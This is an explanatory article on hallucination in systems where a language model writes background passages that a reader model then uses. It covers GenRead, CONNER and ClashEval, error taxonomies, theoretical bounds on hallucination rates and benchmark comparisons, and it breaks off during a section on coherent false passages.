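# Hallucination in passages that language models write for their own use as context

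## Systems in which a model writes the text it then reads

A language model answers questions using what it learned in training and any text supplied with the question. Developers often add supporting text to the input because a model tends to answer better with a relevant page than from its training alone. This text usually comes from a collection of existing documents, such as Wikipedia, but in some systems a language model writes it. The model produces a background article, a set of notes or a summary, which the same model or another one then reads to do a task.

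Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that states something false or invented as fact. A person who receives a hallucinated answer can doubt it, but when the hallucination is in a background article, the next model in the system receives it as evidence.

### Parts and measures

A passage, or context, is text in a model's input that the model is meant to use for its task. The reader is the model that takes a question and one or more passages and gives the answer. The passages come either from a retriever, which finds existing ones in a collection of documents, or from a generator, a language model that writes new ones. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of search across languages, uses the same division into retriever and reader. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering with retrieved passages in the model's input. Parametric knowledge is what a model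 can state from training alone. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Much of the early work used three sets of short factual questions. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia. TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, and WebQuestions takes them from Google's query suggestions. The usual score is exact match (EM), the share of answers that equal an accepted answer after normalisation. *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering* (Su, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes the normal procedure, which puts both answers in lower case and then strips articles, punctuation and surplus spaces.

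Exact match (EM) gives "Geoffrey Palmer" no credit if the accepted answer is "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer", although both name the same actor. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, scored the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on Natural Questions in two ways. It reached 6.0% by EM, but 30.7% when a second model extracted the answer from the response and any extract containing an accepted answer counted as correct. EM is therefore better for comparing systems under one set-up than for judging how much a model knows.

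Factuality is a text's agreement with the world, while faithfulness is an answer's agreement with the passage the reader received, whether or not that passage is true. Designers of RAG systems commonly demand faithfulness. For example, *CMT-RAG* (2026), a system for multi-turn questions, instructs its reader to answer "using only the provided paragraphs". This rule is sensible if the paragraphs come from a trustworthy collection, but it produces a false answer when the paragraph is false.

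*Generate Rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the question was who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, a television series about the search for a missing boy called Will Byers. The generator wrote that Will dies in that episode, killed by a monster called the Demogorgon. The monster does appear in the series, but Will is still alive at the end of the season. The reader's answer, "Will Byers", matched the passage but was wrong. The accepted answer is Benny Hammond, the owner of a diner (a second listing in the paper also accepts Barb, whom the monster kills early in the season).

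### Three designs

Retrieve-then-read is the standard arrangement. As Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, set it out, the retriever takes a question and a collection of documents and returns the passages that it ranks highest. Older retrievers such as BM25 match words. Dense retrievers such as DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) use two trained encoders to turn the question q and each document d into lists of numbers, and rank documents by the product of the two:

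sim(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_P(d)

Many of these experiments retrieve from the English Wikipedia of December 2018, split into about 21 million 100-word passages. More recent systems retrieve repeatedly. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model writes a query, the software runs the search and inserts the results into the model's text between two markers, and the model continues until it gives an answer or reaches its step limit.

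In a generate-then-read system, a generator replaces the document collection. It receives the question and writes one or more passages, which the reader uses as it would use retrieved ones. A hybrid system gives the reader both generated and retrieved passages. When these support different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the reader has to resolve the disagreement.

Retrieved passages can also be false, but unlike a passage that a model has just written, each has a source that someone can look up, correct or remove from the collection.

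Generate-then-read had a forerunner in work on commonsense questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed GPT-3 five examples of a question with a helpful statement beside it. For the question of how many wings penguins have, the statement was that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird. GPT-3 then wrote up to 20 statements for each new question. A second model answered the question once without help and once with each statement, and the system kept the answer in which that model had the most confidence:

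â = argmax_a max_m p(a | q_m)

Here q_m is the question with statement m in front of it, and q_0 is the question alone. When the answering model had no task-specific training, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on a test of numerical common sense and from 44.9% to 55.0% on grade-school science questions.

The selection rule picks the statement that makes the model reading it most confident, without checking whether the statement is true. Two experts examined a sample of selected statements that had changed whether an answer was correct, and judged 83% of them factual and 13% harmful. Of the harmful statements that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, 86% were not factual.

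### How GenRead works

GenRead, the method of Yu and colleagues, extended the idea from common-sense questions to encyclopedic ones, where the generator has to supply names and dates rather than everyday facts. The simplest version has no training examples (a "zero-shot" setting) and uses one model, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, both to write the text and to read it.

The model first receives the question with the instruction "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question." It has no access to Wikipedia, so it writes the document from its parameters alone. It then receives a new prompt containing that document as a passage, the same question, and an instruction to answer with just one entity.

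The reasoning behind the two steps is a standard identity of probability. Let q be the question, a an answer and d_i the documents that the generator might write. Then

p(a|q) = Σ_i p(a|d_i, q) p(d_i|q)

In words, the probability of an answer is the probability that the reader gives it after reading a particular document, weighted by how likely the generator is to write that document, and added up over all documents. Nobody can compute this sum, since the possible documents are practically endless. Yu and colleagues replace it with a single term, for the likeliest document d̂:

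d̂ = argmax_d p(d|q), and the answer is then argmax_a p(a|d̂, q)

In the zero-shot experiments they do not search for d̂ exactly either. The generator simply takes the most probable next word at each step.

The approximation matters for hallucination. In a made-up example, the generator has a 40% chance of writing a document in which Will Byers dies, and chances of 35% and 25% of writing two others in which Benny Hammond dies. The reader always repeats the name it finds. Summing over all three documents gives the answer "Benny" a probability of 60% and "Will" 40%. Using only the most likely document gives "Will", and the reader gets no indication of the generator's uncertainty.

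Su and colleagues' system writes several passages for a question, answers from each separately and takes a majority vote. With a 530-billion-parameter model, exact-match scores rose from 23.0 without passages to 42.0 on Natural Questions, and from 55.3 to 68.6 on TriviaQA. The vote can outweigh an invention that appears in a minority of the passages, but it will select one that the model repeats in most of them. There is some evidence that such repetition is common. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SSRL* that adding more samples to the vote brought only marginal gains on questions of this kind, and suggested that the same wrong answers may recur across samples.

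GenRead also has a version for several passages, intended for a smaller reader that researchers train on the benchmark's own questions. Asking the generator ten times gives ten documents that say much the same thing, even with some randomness in the choice of words. The remedy is to vary the examples in the prompt:

1. Obtain one document for every question in the training set, either from the generator or from a simple retriever.
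2. Use GPT-3 to convert each question and its document into a list of 12,288 numbers, and sort the lists into K clusters with the K-means algorithm, which groups points that lie close together.
3. Draw five question-document pairs from one cluster, place them in the prompt as examples, and have the generator write a document for the new question. Do the same for each cluster, which gives K documents.

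Clustering raised EM by an average of 2.2 points over plain random sampling across the three benchmarks. It increases the chance that at least one document contains the right answer, but it has no step for finding false documents.

### What the method gained

The exact match (EM) scores in the table, from Yu and colleagues, show why someone might let a model write its own evidence. The scores come from 2022 models, so their absolute values are of historical interest.

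| Reader and passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no passage | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| InstructGPT, passage it wrote itself | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| InstructGPT, passage from Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| Trained 3B reader, ten retrieved Wikipedia passages | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Trained 3B reader, ten generated passages | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |

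The difference between the first two rows is surprising because the generator and reader are the same model with the same parameters. The passage adds no new information, yet EM rises by about seven points on Natural Questions and six on WebQuestions, though only 1.5 on TriviaQA. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similarity between writing a document and continuing text, which the model was trained to do. They argue that this gives the model better access to what it knows than asking it directly for an answer.

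A later experiment supports part of this explanation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. This raised accuracy on one set of simple factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of content. They then extracted the facts that the model had recalled in its reasoning, deleted those that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For instance, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal without help, but it could when the earlier kings were listed in its input.

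That last arrangement is nearly the same as generate-then-read and carries the same risk. On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every recalled fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for some of this gap, since they make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a difference when they compared attempts at the same question.

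With the trained readers in the lower rows of the table, generated passages did better on TriviaQA and WebQuestions and worse on Natural Questions. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse result mainly to answers that change over time. They cite an earlier estimate that this applies to about 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, where the accepted answers are from an earlier date. For example, the set accepts only Beijing as the world's largest city, so GenRead's "Tokyo" counts as an error. Part of the deficit therefore comes from the scoring. But generators also have a real disadvantage, because their knowledge stops at their training date, whereas the owner of a document collection can add a new page at any time.

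Retrieval and generation also succeed on different questions. Giving the trained reader both kinds of passage beat using retrieved passages alone by 5.7 points on average, and generated passages alone by 4.4.

A retriever has to encode all of Wikipedia once, but each search after that takes little computation, while a large generator does heavy computation for every question. Yu and colleagues estimate that retrieval takes less computation overall after fewer than 2,500 questions, which weakens the argument for generation on computational grounds. The generator's size also matters. Of four InstructGPT models, only the largest wrote passages that served the trained reader better than retrieved ones.

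Newer models can recall many more facts. Ma and Hewitt report that GPT-5.2, with reasoning on but no passage, answered 57.0% of Natural Questions and 90.8% of TriviaQA correctly by their looser measure. Even so, new versions of the design have appeared. In the system of Fan and colleagues, a model writes a search query, writes the "search results" itself between the markers that would otherwise enclose real ones, and then continues with those results as context. Training rewards the model for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, but not for the truth of the invented results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 43.1 EM over six benchmarks, slightly ahead of the best rival that used Google (41.5).

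When Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the self-written results with real ones, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 30.2 to 47.9, but the Llama model's score fell to 35.5. They suspect that the Llama model had trouble with text unlike its own.

### Where models write their own context today

Few deployed systems follow GenRead exactly, but models now write context for themselves in many places. Some search systems have a model write a hypothetical document and use it to search for real ones. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, write summaries and notes because their input is limited in length. Anthropic offers developers a compaction function, which condenses a long conversation into a summary from which the agent continues, and a memory function, which lets the agent write notes to outside storage and read them in later sessions. ENGRAM,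 the memory engine in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), assembles an agent's context from stored facts, session summaries and raw excerpts of the sessions. The excerpts let a reader check a summary against its source, which an agent that has kept only the summary cannot do.

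## Errors in generated passages: kinds, causes and frequency

### Kinds of error

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) merges several of the many overlapping classifications of hallucination into 11 categories. Seven concern faithfulness, for example output that contradicts the input or omits part of it. The other four concern factuality, and they matter more for a generator that receives only a question. A factual recall error is one wrong fact. A factual inference error muddles several facts, for instance by confusing two people or two periods. A fabricated entity is a person, thing or concept that does not exist, and a fictional attribution is an invented claim about something real.

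Other schemes make distinctions that this one lacks. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, use an older list that separates wrong entities from wrong relations between entities. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, has a heading for confusion about time. Together they give six kinds of error that a generated passage can contain:

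| Kind of error | What the model's text stated | What is true | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Robert Sean Leonard played the judge in the film *Good Will Hunting* | James P. Flynn played the judge | Yu and colleagues |
| Wrong relation | The actor Geoffrey Palmer was also a writer on the sitcom *As Time Goes By* | Palmer acted in the series, but Bob Larbey wrote it | Yu and colleagues |
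| Wrong number or date | The earliest firm evidence of coffee drinking is from the sixth century | The accepted answer is the 15th century | Yu and colleagues |
| Wholly invented entity | An underwater crystal network, the "Sapphire Lattice", makes tropical seas turquoise | No such network exists | Xu and colleagues |
| Invented claim about a real entity | Tsar Nicholas II negotiated secretly with Britain over a new form of monarchy in Eastern Europe | The Tsar is real, but no reliable source supports the claim | Xu and colleagues |
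| Outdated fact | The footballer Lionel Messi plays for Barcelona | Messi left Barcelona in 2021 | Xu and colleagues |

These kinds overlap. Xu and colleagues class the Messi example as an ordinary recall error, although the statement was true for many years. The coffee passage also contradicts itself, because it first traces coffee's history back only to the 10th century.

The Palmer passage contains a false claim that did not affect the answer. The question was who played Lionel in the series, and the passage correctly named Palmer. Counting wrong answers misses errors like this.

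None of these schemes shows how common each kind of error is. Xu and colleagues drew their categories from earlier studies and matched them to existing terms, without sorting a sample of naturally occurring errors. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert errors of each kind into correct answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used GPT-4 in the same way. Their annotators marked 5,777 false stretches of text in five languages, only 145 of them wrong relations, but these proportions reflect the instructions to GPT-4. The annotators judged about 40% of the errors likely or very likely to fool a reader.

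### Rare facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage leads to false statements even if the collection contains none.

The argument compares writing with a simpler task, labelling statements as valid or as errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labelled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

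Wrong labels on this test correspond to false output. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so will write it at least that often. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it gives too little probability to something that occurs in real text. But a model that imitates text well still gives low-probability statements, as a group, their proper share of the total. Nearly all the possible statements in that group are false, so most of the share goes to falsehoods. Adding the two cases together gives

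err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_iiv is its error rate on the labelling test ("is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

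The bound is high when no pattern separates true statements from false ones. A model can learn spelling rules from other words, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. For instance, if 20 of 100 birthday notices concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further notices should concern people who have not appeared at all. The resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

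err ≥ sr − 2/min_c|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This leaves out the correction terms. With δ at zero and 100 million training examples, the formula gives about 18%, and with one million examples only about 8%. They also describe an algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so there is little room for a stronger bound. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or the reply "I don't know".

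The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Real training text contains false statements, which models sometimes repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio relies on a proof that every computable language model gives a wrong output for some inputs. That proof allows only one correct output for each input, so the reply "I don't know" counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues treat that reply as valid, and point out that a program that answers questions from a fixed list and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates. Such a program imitates ordinary text poorly, so its δ is large and the bound does not rule it out. Their theorem therefore explains why pretrained models hallucinate but leaves open whether later training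 can stop it.

A false answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeat a failed question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings give a fairly stable label, although a lucky guess on one of them would also count as recovering the fact. A generate-then-read system can correct a semantic illusion if its request for a passage happens to elicit the right fact, but it can't correct an error this way when no prompt can elicit the fact.

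### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this effort, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a small chance of being right, such as 1 in 365 when guessing a birthday, will therefore score higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth used a rubric that might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

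Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

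Some evidence that guessing can vary separately from knowledge comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that grading caused the difference in wrong answers.

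Exact-match scoring also gives no credit to a system that declines to answer, so it gives developers no reason to build a generator that leaves a blank where it lacks a fact.

### Prompts that demand a passage

GenRead's prompt asks for a background document and does not offer the generator the option to decline. The requested style makes this worse, because encyclopedia articles consist largely of specific names, dates and places. A model may be able to state truthfully only that someone was born in autumn, but the first line of a biography usually gives an exact date.

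An incomplete prompt can also lead a model to invent content. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-3 received incomplete clinical information and responded with fluent but invented prescriptions. The paper sorts the causes of hallucination into those from the data, from training and from use of the finished model. The invented prescriptions could have had more than one of these kinds of cause.

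Allowing a model to decline does not always prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the actual date is in autumn.

### The effect of length

A passage usually makes many claims, and the reader may rely on any of them. If each claim is true with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n claims are true is pⁿ. With p = 0.97, ten claims are all true about 74% of the time, and 20 claims about 54% of the time. If a reader receives ten passages with ten claims each, the chance that all 100 claims are true is about 5%. For a 95% chance that all ten claims in one passage are true, p would have to be about 0.995.

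Real errors are not independent, and one main reason is that the claims in a passage share a subject. A model may have seen thousands of pages about Einstein and a single obituary of someone else, so all its claims about the second person are more likely to be false. In an invented example, each passage contains ten claims. 90% of passages cover familiar subjects and contain no errors, while 10% cover obscure subjects and each claim in them is true with probability 0.7. Averaged over all passages, a claim is true with probability 0.97. The chance that all ten claims in a passage are true is about 90%, compared with 74% if errors were independent, and the obscure passages contain three false claims each on average. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many passages contain an error and understates how many errors the faulty ones contain.

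The other reason is that a model bases each word on what it has already written. In the *Stranger Things* passage, the generator first stated that Will Byers dies and then, in the next sentence, that a monster killed him. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to elaborate on a false premise snowballing. It can make a passage more persuasive because the false claims agree with one another, so a reader that looks for contradictions between them would find none.

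Longer text contained more errors in two studies. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated hallucination in long answers from six families of open models in 30 languages. The models produced more false text in widely used languages because their answers in those languages were longer. The hallucination rate per unit of text had no clear relation to how widely used the language was, but it was higher for smaller models. Researchers who graded generated passages with the CONNER framework also found more errors in longer passages and on rarer topics.

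### What GenRead's errors were

Yu and colleagues examined 100 answers to Natural Questions by hand, from the version of GenRead with a trained reader and several passages.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49 |
| Faulty question or label | 29 |
| Wrong answer, and no passage contained the right one | 12 |
| Wrong answer, although a passage contained the right one | 10 or 12 |

The paper's text reports 12 of these reading errors, but the categories in its table add up to 100 only if there were 10. The text's total of 22 wrong predictions also implies 10.

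Of the 29 faulty cases, 13 had answers that change over time, such as the world's largest city, and 16 had incomplete lists of accepted answers.

Yu and colleagues attribute eight of the 12 cases without a right answer to hallucination, and judge that the passages in the other four simply missed the answer. Hallucination explains eight of the 22 wrong predictions, if 22 is the correct total. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the rate of hallucination errors is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% of questions.

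The number of questions with at least one hallucinated passage was probably higher. If nine passages contained made-up information and the tenth had the right answer, the case would count as a success if the reader chose correctly and as a reading error if it did not. The coffee passage, which gives a date about nine centuries too early, is among the four that supposedly just missed the answer.

Some of the examples of hallucination are questionable. One passage named the Virginia Declaration of Rights, which George Mason drafted in 1776, as the first declaration of human rights. The only answer labelled correct is the Cyrus Cylinder, an ancient Persian artefact. According to Wikipedia, that description of the cylinder came from Iran's pre-revolutionary government, so the passage contradicts a disputed claim.

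### Error rates in current models

These cases come from a 2022 model. Newer tests measure how often models give false answers without search, but their definitions of hallucination vary. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other definitions can count both "I'm not sure" and an invented date as hallucinations.

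*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, separates the two. It covers law, health, business, software and other fields, and its October 2026 version omits questions that had become too easy, so its error rates are likely to be higher than those for everyday subjects. The questions also call for short answers and allow the model to decline, so the results do not directly measure the rate of false claims in passages that a prompt requires the model to write.

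The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A rate of 4% thus means that the model gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a much smaller share of all questions. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. On the same measure, the SimpleQA results above would give rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, though SimpleQA uses different questions.

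The most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Combining the published figures gives an approximate breakdown for two of the leading models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
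|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 could supply more of the facts, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the equivalent rate was about one in nine. Fable would be the better generator for subjects that both models cover well. Carbon's tendency to decline more often would be an advantage for obscure subjects, if the prompt lets it leave gaps.

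## When a false passage produces a false answer

A reader model usually needs only one claim from the passage to answer a short factual question. If that claim is false, the answer is likely to be false too, but errors elsewhere in the passage often do no harm. The answer also depends on the reader model, which may repeat the false claim or answer from its parametric knowledge.

### Errors in the answer and errors beside it

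*Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares two passages on who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, named Billy Hill as the writer and added some history, including a 1936 recording by "American singer Benny Goodman". Goodman was a clarinettist and bandleader, but the question was not about him, and the reader model correctly answered "Billy Hill". FLAN-T5, a smaller model from Google, credited the song to Irving Berlin in a single sentence, and the reader answered "Irving Berlin".

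The same passage can be harmless for one question and harmful for another. If the question had been what Goodman did for a living, LLaMA's passage would probably have produced a false answer.

This is why a count of faulty passages overstates the number of false answers. In the earlier example of passages with ten independent claims, each 97% likely to be true, about 26% of passages contain an error, but only 3% have one in the claim that answers the question. The 3% figure is probably too low for real questions, because people often ask for names, dates and numbers, which Chen and colleagues found models were especially prone to get wrong.

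A true passage can also lead to a false answer if it is about the wrong thing. One question was what to call rain, sleet or snow that contains a high concentration of acids. The retriever DPR returned a description of ice pellets, and the reader model answered "icy rain" instead of "acid rain".

### How CONNER grades passages and answers

These examples come from Chen and colleagues' evaluation with CONNER, their framework for grading generated passages. They drew 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker introduces facts from Wikipedia. FLAN-T5, LLaMA and ChatGPT wrote a passage for each, and DPR retrieved passages for comparison. LLaMA then produced all the answers from these passages, so differences between the answers come from the passages. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

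To grade factuality, the software searches for evidence on each sentence of a passage. A natural language inference (NLI) model then estimates whether a piece of evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

factuality(k) = min_i max_j NLI(s_i, e_ij)

where s_i is sentence i of passage k, and e_ij is the j-th piece of evidence for that sentence. Each sentence gets the score of its best evidence, and the whole passage gets the score of its worst sentence. This is a strict measure, and it takes no account of which sentence answers the question. A passage like LLaMA's could therefore score badly and still produce the right answer.

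Three other measures also concern the passage itself. Relevance is a ranking model's estimate of how well the passage matches the question, and coherence measures how well the parts of the text fit together. Informativeness measures how unlikely the text is according to an older language model, so a false statement can raise it. Chen and colleagues give the example of "Chicago" scoring higher than "Washington" as the capital of the United States.

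Two further measures concern the effect on the answer. Helpfulness compares the passage with passages picked at random from other questions:

helpfulness = max(0, 1 − L(passage) / L(random passages))

L is the reader's loss on the right answer, which is low when the reader gives that answer a high probability. A passage that makes the reader certain of the right answer scores 1, and one no better than a random passage scores 0.

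Validity measures whether the answer is correct. For Natural Questions, a natural language inference model compares the reader's answer with the accepted one, so "PRC" can count as a match for "China". Three annotators rated a sample of passages and answers, and validity agreed with their ratings better than exact match did.

### How much factuality matters

The table gives the results on Natural Questions when the generators received no examples in the prompt.

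| Source of the passages | Supported by evidence | Unverified | Contradicted | Relevance | Validity of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 32.5% |

ChatGPT's passages had less support than the retrieved ones but led to more correct answers. Chen and colleagues conclude from results like this that lower factuality does not significantly hinder the task, and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

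The comparison is a weak test of that claim, because few of ChatGPT's passages were clearly false. Most of the shortfall in support came from text that the software could not verify, and only 2.8% contradicted the evidence. The retrieved passages also had an advantage on this measure, because they and the evidence both came from Wikipedia.

The paper's own correlations suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues used Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two scores rank items in the same order. For generated passages, the correlation between factuality and validity was 0.15 on Natural Questions and 0.24 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Both are statistically significant, and no other property had a stronger correlation with validity on either dataset. The correlations between relevance and validity were only −0.02 and 0.09.

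Relevance mattered more than factuality for the passages that DPR retrieved for Natural Questions, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.04 respectively. But nearly all of those passages were accurate, so differences in factuality could explain little. The claim that factuality matters less than relevance therefore fits retrieved text better than generated text.

Correlations of 0.15 and 0.24 are still small. This is partly expected because the score depends on the worst sentence anywhere in the passage, and that sentence often has nothing to do with the answer. A score for only the claim that answers the question would probably correlate much more strongly with validity.

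FLAN-T5 gives the clearest evidence of harm. Its passages led to fewer correct answers than the retrieved ones, and their helpfulness was zero, the lowest possible score. Without that floor, the score would be −0.146, meaning the reader's loss on the right answer was on average about 15% higher than with random passages written for other questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to frequent errors in critical information.

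Some of the harm may come from irrelevance, since FLAN-T5's passages were also the least relevant. When FLAN-T5 received examples in its prompt, the supported share fell to 20.8%, but validity rose slightly, to 34.7%. However, the three factuality figures for that run add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong.

Generated passages did not outperform retrieved ones in every case. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where validity measures whether evidence supports the reply, replies scored higher with LLaMA's passages than with retrieved ones (63.5% against 61.5%), but lower with ChatGPT's (59.8%).

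Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the passages by having ChatGPT write five for each question and keeping the one with the best weighted total for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but validity rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%. The selection made the right answer more probable on average but did not often change which answer the reader gave.

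### When the reader knows better

A reader that can answer a question correctly without the passage may still do so when the passage's answering claim is false. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often readers keep their correct answer when a document contradicts it. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or comical ones.

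Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4o at rejecting false documents and about as good at using correct ones. When the models had answered correctly without a document and were then shown a false one, GPT-4o switched to the false answer in 60.8% of cases and Opus in 31.3%. The rates for the other four models were between 40.1% and 62.6%. When the model had been wrong and the document was right, both GPT-4o and Opus accepted the correction about 90% of the time.

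The size of the error affected whether the model repeated it. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 20 mg, while the source gave 30 mg. The model repeated the document's figure when it was 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg, which was also wrong. Rejecting a false passage helps only if the model's own knowledge is correct.

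Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, as the probability it gave its answer before seeing the document. For each ten-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, so even high confidence gave only partial protection.

This is a particular problem when the same model writes and reads the passage. The model tends to write false claims about things it knows poorly, and it also has little confidence about those things as a reader. The *ClashEval* figures for false documents cover only cases in which the reader knew the answer, so they probably understate how often a model accepts its own errors. Semantic illusions are an exception, because in those cases the model knows the fact.

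The wording of the prompt can affect how often the reader model follows a false passage. GPT-4 followed documents less often when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to stick strictly to the text. Many RAG systems, including CMT-RAG, use the strict instruction.

Wu and colleagues also tested a correction that uses the model's confidence. Each model answers once with the document and once without. Models tend to be more confident when they have a document, so the system converts each answer's probability into a percentile among answers of the same type, then keeps the answer with the higher percentile. In cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model ignore a correct document more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

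### Coherent passages are more persuasive

A document with one altered fact may still contain clues to the truth. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, compared documents edited this way with passages that a model wrote from scratch. Their edits replaced one name with another and left the rest of the text unchanged. When one edit produced "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered that the US capital was Washington D.C.

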